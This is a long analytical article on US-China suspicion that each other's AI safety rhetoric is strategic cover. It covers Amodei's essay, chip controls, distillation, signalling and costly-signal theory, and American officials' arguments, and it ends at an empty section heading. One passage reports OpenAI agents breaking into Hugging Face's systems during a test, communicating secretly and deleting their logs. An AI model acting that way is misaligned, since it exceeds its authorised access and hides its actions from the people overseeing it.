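# Suspicion between the United States and China that the other's AI safety talk is strategic cover

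## The two suspicions and the background they need

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on developers to slow the improvement of their AI models. Amodei (2026) listed losing control of AI systems among the dangers, and he also urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Within two days a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry had complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

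The United States and China are the two leading powers in AI. Officials in both countries say AI carries serious risks, but officials and analysts in each doubt that the other side means it. AI safety is the work and the rules meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Americans often suspect that China talks about AI safety to win concessions, while Chinese officials and analysts often see American statements about it as cover for holding China back.

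### What each side suspects

The American suspicion is that China uses AI safety talk to get advanced chips or to gain time to catch up. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a Chinese government that presents itself as a responsible partner on safety can ask Washington to relax those restrictions in exchange for cooperation. China's best models also trail America's, so an agreement that slowed all frontier developers, or put lighter duties on the weaker party, would let Chinese developers catch up. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times described a familiar pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and wins easier terms, citing China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration as precedents. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted Xi Jinping's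 aims at that month's summit as buying time and forestalling new export controls. That interpretation covered the whole summit, including trade and Taiwan, so it supports the suspicion about AI safety talk only indirectly.

The Chinese suspicion is that American safety talk is either a pretext for denying China technology or a way to write rules for others to obey. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see a "trap" in any American proposal to limit a capability. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* makes both complaints, accusing Amodei of wanting to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut it out of global AI governance. Access to more chips would address the first complaint but not the second, since China could still object to rules it had no part in making.

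Amodei does not speak for the American government, which complicates the Chinese reading. President Trump played down the call for a slowdown the day after it appeared. Later that month, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on "super intelligence", Washington's new name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who wrote at the time that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The charge that Washington wants to write international rules fits poorly with an administration that refuses them, but the chip restrictions remain, so the charge of technology denial is unaffected. Chinese statements also differ. The Foreign Ministry's reply did not mention containment, at least in Xinhua's short report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward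 sound global AI governance* (2026). That accusation came from Global Times, which belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

Each side also tends to take the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. Two months later, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind, and that Chinese concern about losing control of AI was growing. A country that is both behind and worried has two reasons to negotiate, and outsiders will have trouble telling which one is motivating it.

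Sincere concern is worry about AI risk that would shape a state's conduct even if it brought no advantage over the rival. Strategic use is voicing that worry for the advantage it brings, whether or not the worry is real. Mixed motives are present when a government has both. Amodei's essay shows how easily the two combine, though he heads a company, not a government. Global Times was right that the essay contained measures against China. Amodei stated them openly and defended them on safety grounds, because he thinks a Chinese lead would itself be a grave danger. A demand that serves national advantage therefore does not show whether the worry voiced with it is real.

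### Frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lead in building them. Chinese models are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable, according to ABC News. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top laboratories complain of a shortage of computing power and that some doubt they will ever catch up. China's public strategy puts the spread of AI through industry ahead of frontier research, so Chinese diplomats can argue that the United States is the one driving the most dangerous advances. Some Americans wonder whether the strategy is cover for a hidden programme, although most of the insiders who spoke to the Los Angeles Times accepted it as genuine.

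Loss of control means an AI system acting in ways that people can no longer direct or stop. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person wants. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times, and an independent investigation found that the agents had communicated secretly and edited and deleted their activity logs. The agents could still be stopped, so this was a partial case. The larger fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can follow. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can examine its inner workings, and whether they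 will hold it back when something looks wrong. A foreign government can observe very little of this.

### Chips, distillation and open weights

The export controls in this dispute are American rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Training an AI model adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, through an enormous amount of arithmetic, and specialised chips do many of these calculations at once. A developer with fewer or slower chips must train smaller models, wait longer or run fewer experiments, and it can serve fewer users once the model is finished. The equipment restrictions work more slowly, by making it harder for China to produce its own substitutes.

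US rules on China's access to chips keep changing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese firms had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own supply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had just tightened access to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese entities can rent computing power without importing anything. Amodei had asked for a crackdown on such remote access two months earlier, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The timing does not show that his essay led to the new rules, but it would hardly have reassured a reader in Beijing who already thought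 safety was a pretext.

Chip controls slow both dangerous and useful work. An American official who wants to keep a hazardous capability from spreading would support the same rule as one who wants to keep a commercial lead, so no one can infer the motive from the rule alone. Describing Beijing's difficulty to ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it from China while restricting China's computing power.

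Distillation is training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from the start, so it offers a way round a chip shortage. According to the Los Angeles Times, a White House memo of April 2026 accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, stripping out safety protections in the process, but did not say that Beijing endorsed them. In September the FBI and two other American agencies repeated the accusation against Chinese developers. China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless, said that many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

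An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can alter or remove the safeguards. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Xi has made openness part of China's diplomacy. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he urged countries in July to use open-source AI and later proposed an open-source community among the BRICS group of emerging economies. In his essay, Amodei instead treats the weights of frontier models as something to guard against theft. American critics can point to open release as proof that China does not take misuse seriously, and Chinese officials can say that closed models and chip controls prove American safety means keeping the technology for Americans.

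### What "AI safety" covers in each capital

In American usage, "AI safety" usually refers to misuse, accidents and loss of control. Chinese official usage covers those but also includes content control and political security, meaning the security of Communist Party rule. The two are easier to conflate because one Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. In September 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, published an article on AI risk. The Los Angeles Times summarised it as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Party control. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) describes what is apparently the same article but highlights a different passage, in which the author accuses "certain nations" of using their AI advantage to hinder other countries' innovation.

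An American who hears "AI safety" from a Chinese official may therefore conclude that the subject is censorship. But a ruling party that fears for its power can also sincerely fear a system that nobody controls, even if its reasons are selfish. Remler granted that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI but thought it a "huge leap" to infer that Beijing would see this as a matter for international negotiation. Americans also use the term loosely. According to Stan, in the talks before the September summit the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, a category that can include much more than accidents.

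### Official contacts, 2023 to 2026

- **November 2023, Woodside, California:** Biden and Xi hold the first high-level talks on the dangers of AI.
- **May 2024, Geneva:** government delegations meet to discuss AI risk.
- **November 2024, Lima:** Biden and Xi agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.
- **May 2026, Beijing:** Trump and Xi agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
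- **September 2026, Washington:** Trump and Xi agree on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.
- **November 2026, Shenzhen:** Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account, that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI.

Sources from both sides support the Beijing entry, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* also records the agreement to launch a dialogue. The Shenzhen entry has weaker support because, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, no written statement from the talks included the military commitment. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

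### "Super intelligence" and AI

Since September 2026 the American government has said "super intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else says AI. Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Trump proposed the change at the United Nations on 22 September, arguing that "artificial" suggests something unreal. The White House then announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China has not adopted it. In accounts of the same Shenzhen meeting in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent speaks of decisions that "SI makes", while the Chinese state news agency reports Xi asking that "AI remains under human control".

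Researchers already used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would far outperform people at practically everything, and the Los Angeles Times judged current systems nowhere close to that. Both senses now appear in a single VOA report, which quotes Trump's opposition to anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, by which he means AI in general, and a member of Congress who wants to ban artificial superintelligence, by which she means the hypothetical kind. In September Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI urged Washington to put superintelligence on the agenda with Beijing. The two governments then set up a dialogue with the word in its title, but it is unclear from the title alone whether they will discuss the hypothetical systems Leahy meant.

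### What a warning needs

According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent has said the new dialogue is meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents. An alert is useful only if the government receiving it is willing to believe it. If a company in one country lost control of a group of agents and they spread into foreign networks, its government might ask the other to disconnect some data centres. Officials who assume that all AI safety talk is strategic would suspect a trick to halt their own development, or a cover story for a state cyberattack, and would lose hours or days finding out. But believing a false alarm also does harm, through lost work and perhaps a lost lead, so suspicion is not simply foolish.

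The agreement does little to help them decide. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The same difficulty affects slower warnings, such as a laboratory's finding that a common training method produces models that deceive their operators. If a government discounts all of its rival's statements about AI risk equally, it can't tell a true and urgent warning from an attempt to gain an advantage, and the rival has less reason to send the warning.

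## What theory says could separate a sincere warning from a strategic one

A government that hears a warning about AI from its rival needs to know whether the rival would have sent the same warning without being worried. Economists study such problems as signalling games, in which a sender knows something about itself that a receiver does not. The sender says or does something, and the receiver draws a conclusion and responds. Here the sender knows whether its worry about AI is real, and the receiver can respond by easing export controls, agreeing to a slowdown or ignoring the message.

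*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the field, describes two extreme kinds of equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither party could do better by changing only its own part. In a separating equilibrium, senders with different hidden facts send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they all send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it. In these terms, officials in each capital suspect that the other's AI safety talk is a pooling signal, which a worried government and an unworried one would both send.

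### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo gives the usual reason for discounting it, which is that benign and malign actors could equally take an action that requires no sacrifice, so it gives observers no credible information about their plans. Most speeches about AI risk fit this description. A minister can call for human control of AI without spending anything or giving up any option.

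Sobel's account narrows that conclusion. Words alone reveal nothing about the sender when every kind of sender wants the same response. Skilled and unskilled job applicants both want the higher wage, so both would claim to be skilled, and an employer who knows this pays everyone the same. Similarly, Beijing would like better chips whether or not it worries about AI, so Washington can't judge whether the worry is sincere from a speech about AI risk accompanying a request for chips. Washington would likewise prefer a China with less computing power whether or not it feared an accident there.

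Words can carry information when different senders want different responses. In a model by Crawford and Sobel, one party knows how much a public project should cost and the other sets the budget. The informed party always wants to spend somewhat more than the other does. It cannot credibly name an exact figure, because the other would assume some exaggeration, but it can credibly say whether the right figure is in a high range or a low one. The closer their interests, the more precise the informed party can credibly be.

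Washington and Beijing share an interest in avoiding an AI system that nobody controls, so some honest talk on that subject is possible even between rivals. How much is possible depends on how the listener responds to a warning. If American officials shut down American data centres whenever China reported runaway AI agents, Beijing could gain by making a false report. It would have little reason to make one if they instead asked for the logs and offered engineers to examine the Chinese system.

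Warnings have sometimes worked between wary powers. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes a nineteenth-century case in which the Tsar of Russia expected Germany to promise neutrality if he went to war with Austria. The German chancellor, Bismarck, warned that Germany would not permit a "death-blow" to Austria, and a Russian diplomat gave that warning as the reason Russia abandoned the idea. Bismarck gave up nothing, in the ordinary sense, by sending the message. But it disturbed the Tsar for days, and Bismarck would have had little reason to upset him if he had not meant it.

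Talk can also fail between parties whose interests match completely. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to choose words with care, and then the listener is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Officials who discount everything the rival says about AI may therefore help produce the empty talk they expect. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but think that officials who consistently stress the same aims give a rival some noisy evidence.

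### Costly signals and indices

A costly signal is an act that a state would be unwilling to perform if it lacked the motive it claims. Much of the thinking about such acts goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) treated bargaining, threats and surprise attack as parts of one subject, and examined how two sides that both prefer peace can frighten each other into war. He also noticed that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. In a line that Patell and Guest quote, he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it, for example, shows the enemy that it can't retreat.

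Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, extended this work from threats to how states read one another in general. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* summarises the distinction Jervis drew between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are messages about intentions that a state can produce "on the cheap", while indices are evidence of its future behaviour that is too costly, or too much a part of its basic make-up, to fake.

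Snyder traces today's "cheap talk" and "costly signals" to Jervis's distinction between signals and indices, but an index need not be a message. The money a government spends on testing its own AI models, or the questions its regulators ask laboratories in private, may reveal worry even though neither was meant for a foreign audience. Jervis knew that states also manipulate indices. If Beijing learns that Washington judges it by its testing budget, for example, it can increase that budget for show.

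James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) divides costly signals into sinking costs and tying hands. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. A leader ties his hands by making a commitment that a domestic audience will punish him for abandoning. In AI safety, a government sinks costs when it builds an institute to test models. It ties its hands when it publicly promises not to build a certain kind of system, if a domestic audience would punish it for breaking the promise. Many acts do both, and Slantchev argues that this is true of military moves, which use up resources and also make backing down harder.

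*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong, adds two more mechanisms, instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory. A state pays reducible costs at once but can recover some of them later. Bomb shelters are the standard example, because they are expensive to build but reduce a state's losses if it goes to war.

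Reducible costs have a close parallel in AI safety. Emergency systems for shutting down a runaway model cost money now and are useful only if a model runs away. A government that expects such accidents will think the systems can recover part of their cost, while one that considers the danger imaginary will not. The same systems are therefore more expensive, in effect, for a government that does not believe its own warnings.

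### The separating condition

A high price alone does not make an act convincing. Suppose that being believed is worth *b* to a state, because belief brings trust, chips or an agreement. An act then separates sincere states from strategic ones only under this condition:

cost to the sincere state < *b* < cost to the strategic state

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a state (*b* = 10), and an act carries a burden of 6 for a sincere state and 14 for a strategic one. The sincere state gains 4 by acting. The strategic state would lose 4, so it does not act, and the rival can believe any state that does. If the strategic state's burden were only 9, it would gain 1 by copying the act, and the rival would learn nothing. If instead the sincere state's burden were 11, neither would act. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what being believed is worth to Washington or Beijing.

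The same act can be harder for one state than for another, for a reason Michael Spence gave in his work on education, the standard example in Sobel's survey. A degree can show talent, even if the student learns nothing useful, because talented students can earn one more easily. The general requirement, which economists call the single-crossing condition, is that senders with more of the hidden quality find it easier to send a stronger signal.

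With AI warnings, the hidden quality is worry. A worried state loses less by holding back its best laboratories because it thinks the delay will prevent accidents. Suppose a one-year delay would lose either state 14 in progress. If the worried state values preventing accidents at 8, its net loss is 6, while the unworried state loses the full 14. Had the delay lost it only 5 in progress, the worried state would have held its laboratories back even if the rival never noticed.

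States can also differ in how much they value being believed. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's strategy at the end of the Cold War to study how mistrustful states could reassure each other. He found that trustworthy states can do so if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A first concession exposes the state that makes it, and a state that wants lasting cooperation will accept more exposure than one that only hopes to exploit the other side. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this model in the laboratory.

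Patell and Guest think this pattern reverses in the most extreme AI scenario, in which one country gains a lead so large that it could impose its will on all others. They stress that such a lead may be technically impossible. But a state approaching one would want to avoid a preventive attack, and an aggressive state would gain more from avoiding it than a restrained state, because it is waiting for the chance to dominate. If being believed is worth 10 to the restrained state and 16 to the aggressive one, the aggressive state could spend 14 to be believed, more than the restrained state would, and still come out 2 ahead. So no amount of up-front spending can separate the two. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word is more promising, but it would have to exceed everything the state could win by domination.

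Rewards cause a similar problem when the stakes are lower. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* models a state that answers cooperation with cooperation. The more reliably it does so, the more reason hostile states have to behave well, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of their intentions. Suppose Washington offered to relax chip controls in return for strict Chinese safety rules, and the offer raised *b* from 10 to 15. A strategic Beijing would then adopt the rules too, because 15 exceeds the 14 it would lose by doing so. The rules might still be worth having, because they would make Chinese models safer whatever the motive, but they would no longer be evidence that Beijing was worried. Washington would have to choose between using the reward to get the rules and learning Beijing's motive.

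### How far evidence should move a belief

Few acts separate governments perfectly, so observers have to think in degrees. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision:

P(sincere, given the evidence) = P(evidence if sincere) × P(sincere) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is sincerely worried about AI, and Beijing then gives a speech on the subject. The analyst expects a sincere government to give such a speech 95% of the time and a strategic one 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 hypothetical governments, 300 are sincere, and 285 of those give the speech. Of the 700 strategic ones, 630 give it. So 285 of the 915 governments that give the speech are sincere, or about 31%, and hearing it raises the analyst's estimate by about one percentage point.

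If the speech is replaced with an act that a sincere government would perform 60% of the time and a strategic one 10% of the time, 180 sincere and 70 strategic governments among the 1,000 would perform it. The analyst's belief that the government is sincere would then rise from 30% to 72%. These figures are also illustrative, and a Chinese analyst could do the same arithmetic about an American speech and act.

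How far the analyst revises the estimate depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is about 1.06 for the speech and 6 for the act. An observation is discriminating evidence when that ratio is far from 1. Silence would change the estimate more than the speech did. Since 15 sincere governments and 70 strategic ones fail to give the speech, the estimated chance that a silent government is sincere would fall from 30% to about 18%. This gives every government a reason to make the speech. Repeating it adds little. Ten independent speeches would raise the estimate from 30% to about 42%, but one government's speeches are not independent, because the same officials write them for the same reasons.

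Two analysts can agree on every fact and still disagree about how likely a strategic government would be to perform the act. One who puts that likelihood at 55% instead of 10% ends up about 32% confident that the government is sincere, hardly above the starting point. Past cases can inform this disagreement because it is about how deceivers behave. But if an analyst raises the estimate after every friendly act until it matches the one for a sincere government, no such act can change the analyst's mind.

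### Why most safety acts prove little

Chip controls don't show whether American warnings about AI are sincere, because a worried American government and one that only wanted to keep its lead would both impose them. If an analyst in Beijing thinks either government would be 90% likely to impose controls, a 30% belief in American sincerity stays at 30% after the controls are imposed. This holds even though controls reduce American firms' sales and invite Chinese retaliation, because a government seeking advantage would accept both to keep its lead.

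Much of what Beijing does and asks for would also make sense if its safety concerns were insincere. A country that trails in AI would gain from an international slowdown whether or not it worried about AI. A ruling party that fears losing power would control what chatbots say even if it didn't worry about humans losing control of AI. In both China and the United States, guarding a laboratory against theft protects the public from misuse and also helps protect the country's lead from its rival.

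The useful cases are those in which the two motives would lead to different conduct. Concern and advantage-seeking part company in situations like these:

| Situation | Conduct to expect from concern | Conduct to expect from advantage-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| A safety measure would slow the country's own best laboratories | Accept at least some of the delay | Avoid the measure, or apply it only to weaker firms |
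| A safety finding would help the rival prevent an accident | Share it | Keep it, or sell it for a concession |
| Foreigners cannot see whether officials enforce a rule | Enforce it anyway | Let it lapse |
| The country moves from behind to ahead, or the reverse | Keep asking for roughly the same limits | Change the request to suit the new position |

Even these cases can be hard to interpret. A government may refuse to slow its own laboratories because it thinks its rival is more reckless and fears what would happen if the rival took the lead. That is Amodei's reason for combining chip controls with a slowdown, and it is compatible with real worry. A finding that helps a rival make its models safer may also help make them more useful, so reluctance to share it is ambiguous. Unseen enforcement is hard to observe, at least until documents leak or archives open. A country's position in the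 race may take years to change, and in that time its government could honestly change its mind because of new evidence about AI risk.

### Mixed motives

The arithmetic above allowed only two kinds of government, sincere or strategic. In fact whether a government worries about AI risk is one matter, and whether it uses talk of that risk to gain on its rival is another. Every combination of answers is possible:

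| | Uses safety talk for advantage | Does not use safety talk for advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Worried about AI risk** | Mixed motives: backs measures that bring both safety and advantage, accepts some losses for safety, and bargains over the rest | Concern alone: backs safety measures even when they favour the rival |
| **Not worried about AI risk** | Strategic use alone: backs measures that bring advantage and drops them when the advantage goes | Neither: repeats standard phrases and does little |

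"Sincere or strategic?" is often a badly posed question because a government can believe its own warning and also seek an advantage from it, as most governments probably do. A Chinese request for chips in a meeting about AI safety, or an American official's remark that a safety rule helps his country stay ahead, shows that a government seeks an advantage but not whether it believes the warning.

It makes more sense to ask how much advantage a government would give up for a given gain in safety. The worried state in the earlier example valued a year's restraint at 8, so it would accept a loss of 5 even if no one was watching, but would refuse a loss of 14 unless being believed made up the difference. An observer would call that state sincere after seeing only the first decision and strategic after seeing only the second.

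A state may seek advantage out of fear. Jervis's best-known idea, in Snyder's account, is the security dilemma, in which whatever one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, so states that want only security can end up in an arms race. Washington might want to lead in AI because it fears what Beijing would do with a lead, and Beijing might want to catch up because it fears what Washington would do with one, without either wanting to dominate. Jervis thought the dilemma eased when defence had the advantage over attack and when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, since a data centre that trains a medical model can also train one for cyberattacks.

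### Where the theory stops helping

Signalling models treat each government as one person with one fixed motive. But American signals come from the president, several agencies, Congress and a handful of companies, which disagree about AI. China's Foreign Ministry, security services and laboratories have different jobs and may have different worries. A receiver can easily attribute a signal to the wrong sender. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. On that view, a company's reckless release or a chief executive's essay looks like government policy.

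Motives also change with the people who hold office. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A signal that would be credible from a government with a fixed character may not be credible from one whose officials and aims will change. The US administration that sent a delegation to Geneva in May 2024 left office the following January. Even good evidence of its sincerity was little help in judging its successor's. Laws and budgets that outlast an administration are better evidence than the convictions of one official, though a successor can repeal a law or cut a budget.

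Tying hands depends on an audience that will punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

A receiver can also misread a costly, sincere act. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) notes that a government that evacuates civilians out of prudence may seem to be preparing for war, and that one that holds back its weapons may seem to be abandoning an ally. If an American laboratory delayed a model for safety reasons, Chinese officials could suspect that it was keeping the model for the military. They would also struggle to estimate what the delay cost, and a receiver can use the separating condition only if it has some idea of the costs.

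A government that sincerely worries about AI risk may still break an agreement about it. Such a government might value the possible outcomes as follows: 10 if its rival stops dangerous work while it secretly carries on, 8 if both stop, 2 if both carry on, and 0 if it stops alone. Its worry is real, because it much prefers both stopping to both carrying on. Yet it does better by carrying on, scoring 10 instead of 8 if the rival stops and 2 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. Worry can strengthen the temptation to carry on if officials believe their own engineers would handle a dangerous system more carefully than the rival's.

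In Kydd's theory, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. A government could be frightened of AI without being trustworthy in that sense, and another could keep its promises without fearing AI, because inspectors would catch it if it cheated. Two governments that doubt each other's sincerity can therefore still reach a workable agreement if each can check what the other does, and a government convinced of its rival's sincerity would still need to check.

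## What American officials and analysts suspect, and on what grounds

Chris McGuire has made the fullest public case for the American suspicion. He worked on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, including on the chip controls, and before that on nuclear arms control with Russia. His essay *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, predicted that China would "not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He bases this prediction on four claims about Beijing, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

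### McGuire's four claims

McGuire's main claim is that Beijing worries far more about falling further behind the United States than about the dangers the two countries share. He accepts that such dangers exist, since a terrorist who built a biological weapon with an AI model could kill people in both countries, and he thinks the two will eventually have to cooperate. But he put China about eight months behind and said Beijing thinks it can close the gap. A smaller gap would make it easier for China to threaten the United States with AI and would bring Chinese companies more of the revenue. He cites the smuggling of American chips and the distillation of American models as evidence. Both are good evidence that China wants to catch up, but they don't show that it is indifferent to the danger.

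McGuire also holds that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get that technology, and Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks, gives an account that supports him. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center says the Americans took the task seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". *Symbolic Summit Carries Vital Political Meaning*, by the Shanghai scholar Su Liuqiang (2026), lists easier high-tech export controls among Beijing's aims for the May summit. But Su was describing the whole summit, including tariffs and Taiwan, and Beijing openly wants the controls eased. The main evidence that it uses safety talk to get them eased is the single meeting in Geneva.

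The third claim concerns arms control. McGuire expects Beijing to regard any limit on its AI as arms control. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China never lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He says Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing of substance in nuclear talks before the crisis, but within nine months after it they had signed agreements on a hotline and on limiting nuclear tests.

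He is probably right about that, but it makes a Chinese refusal weaker evidence of indifference. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. A strategist who believes that Washington used treaties to beat Moscow would refuse to sign one about AI even if he feared runaway AI.

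McGuire gives no examples to support the last claim, that China has a poor record of keeping its arms-control commitments. American diplomats quoted in *MAD problem* offer an example from climate diplomacy, where China ended talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. That is a reason to expect trouble in AI talks, because it shows Beijing using a dialogue as leverage, but it does not show Beijing breaking an agreement it had signed.

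McGuire concludes that no effective agreement is possible while China thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for breaking one. Beijing did agree in 2024 that humans would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. He calls that sensible but doubts it is a model for agreements that would constrain China's AI development.

### Dialogue joined to maximum pressure

McGuire considers three ways to change Beijing's calculation. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaved well. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to do what the Cuban missile crisis did. Or it could hold talks while tightening the controls, which is what he recommends. The talks would cover only safety, not export controls. A "maximum pressure" campaign would stop China from buying, renting or smuggling American chips, or making its own with American equipment.

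He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms, and that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that a China that far behind would see even modest limits on American AI as worth negotiating for. It would also be more likely to keep its side of a deal, because it would expect superior American models to help Washington catch it cheating.

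In a May policy memo reported by the news site Domino Theory, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products with less testing, and both governments might hesitate to regulate. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group replied that a strategy of "sharper competitive denial" would make technical safety talks harder, and that the memo did not explain how the talks would continue under it.

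McGuire's remedy has two further weak points. He says that any agreement reached now would be "impossible to verify", but he does not explain how better American models would detect, for example, a hidden Chinese training run. His remedy also requires the United States to accept limits when its lead is longest and it needs them least. Beijing has some reason to doubt that it would. In September Trump agreed to an incident channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he did announce "joint guardrails" with Xi, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

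American distrust also predates the Geneva talks that McGuire cites as grounds for it, though the talks may have confirmed it. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire told his colleague Sebastian Mallaby that Biden officials had considered managing AI jointly with China. They rejected the idea as "profoundly more risky" than a large American lead, partly because they did not expect China to work with them in good faith. They imposed export controls in October 2022, nineteen months before Chinese diplomats complained about them in Geneva.

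### Remler's doubt about Chinese modesty

Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, also took part in the Geneva talks. He distrusts China's claim to care more about applying AI than about reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that China had not fallen behind on purpose. Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, he said, and many were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, the powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. That reaction suggests they are interested in the most advanced AI.

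Remler describes the ambition of engineers and company leaders, which the government may not share. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, still thought in May that the Chinese were not as "AGI-pilled" as the Americans and that they found talk of losing control of AI rather abstract. Money may also explain part of the lag. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at Carnegie, contrasted OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for the leading Chinese companies that have gone public. A government determined to reach AGI first could presumably have done more to narrow that gap.

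Remler and Sullivan could both be right if Chinese laboratories want AGI while officials care more about factories. Chinese diplomats who profess indifference to AGI would then be describing their government accurately but leaving out the country's companies. Remler does not conclude that Washington should avoid talks. Stokes and Remler (2026), writing for the think tank CNAS, saw an opportunity for Trump to set "rules of the road" for AI in warfare.

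### The WTO and the 2015 cyber agreement

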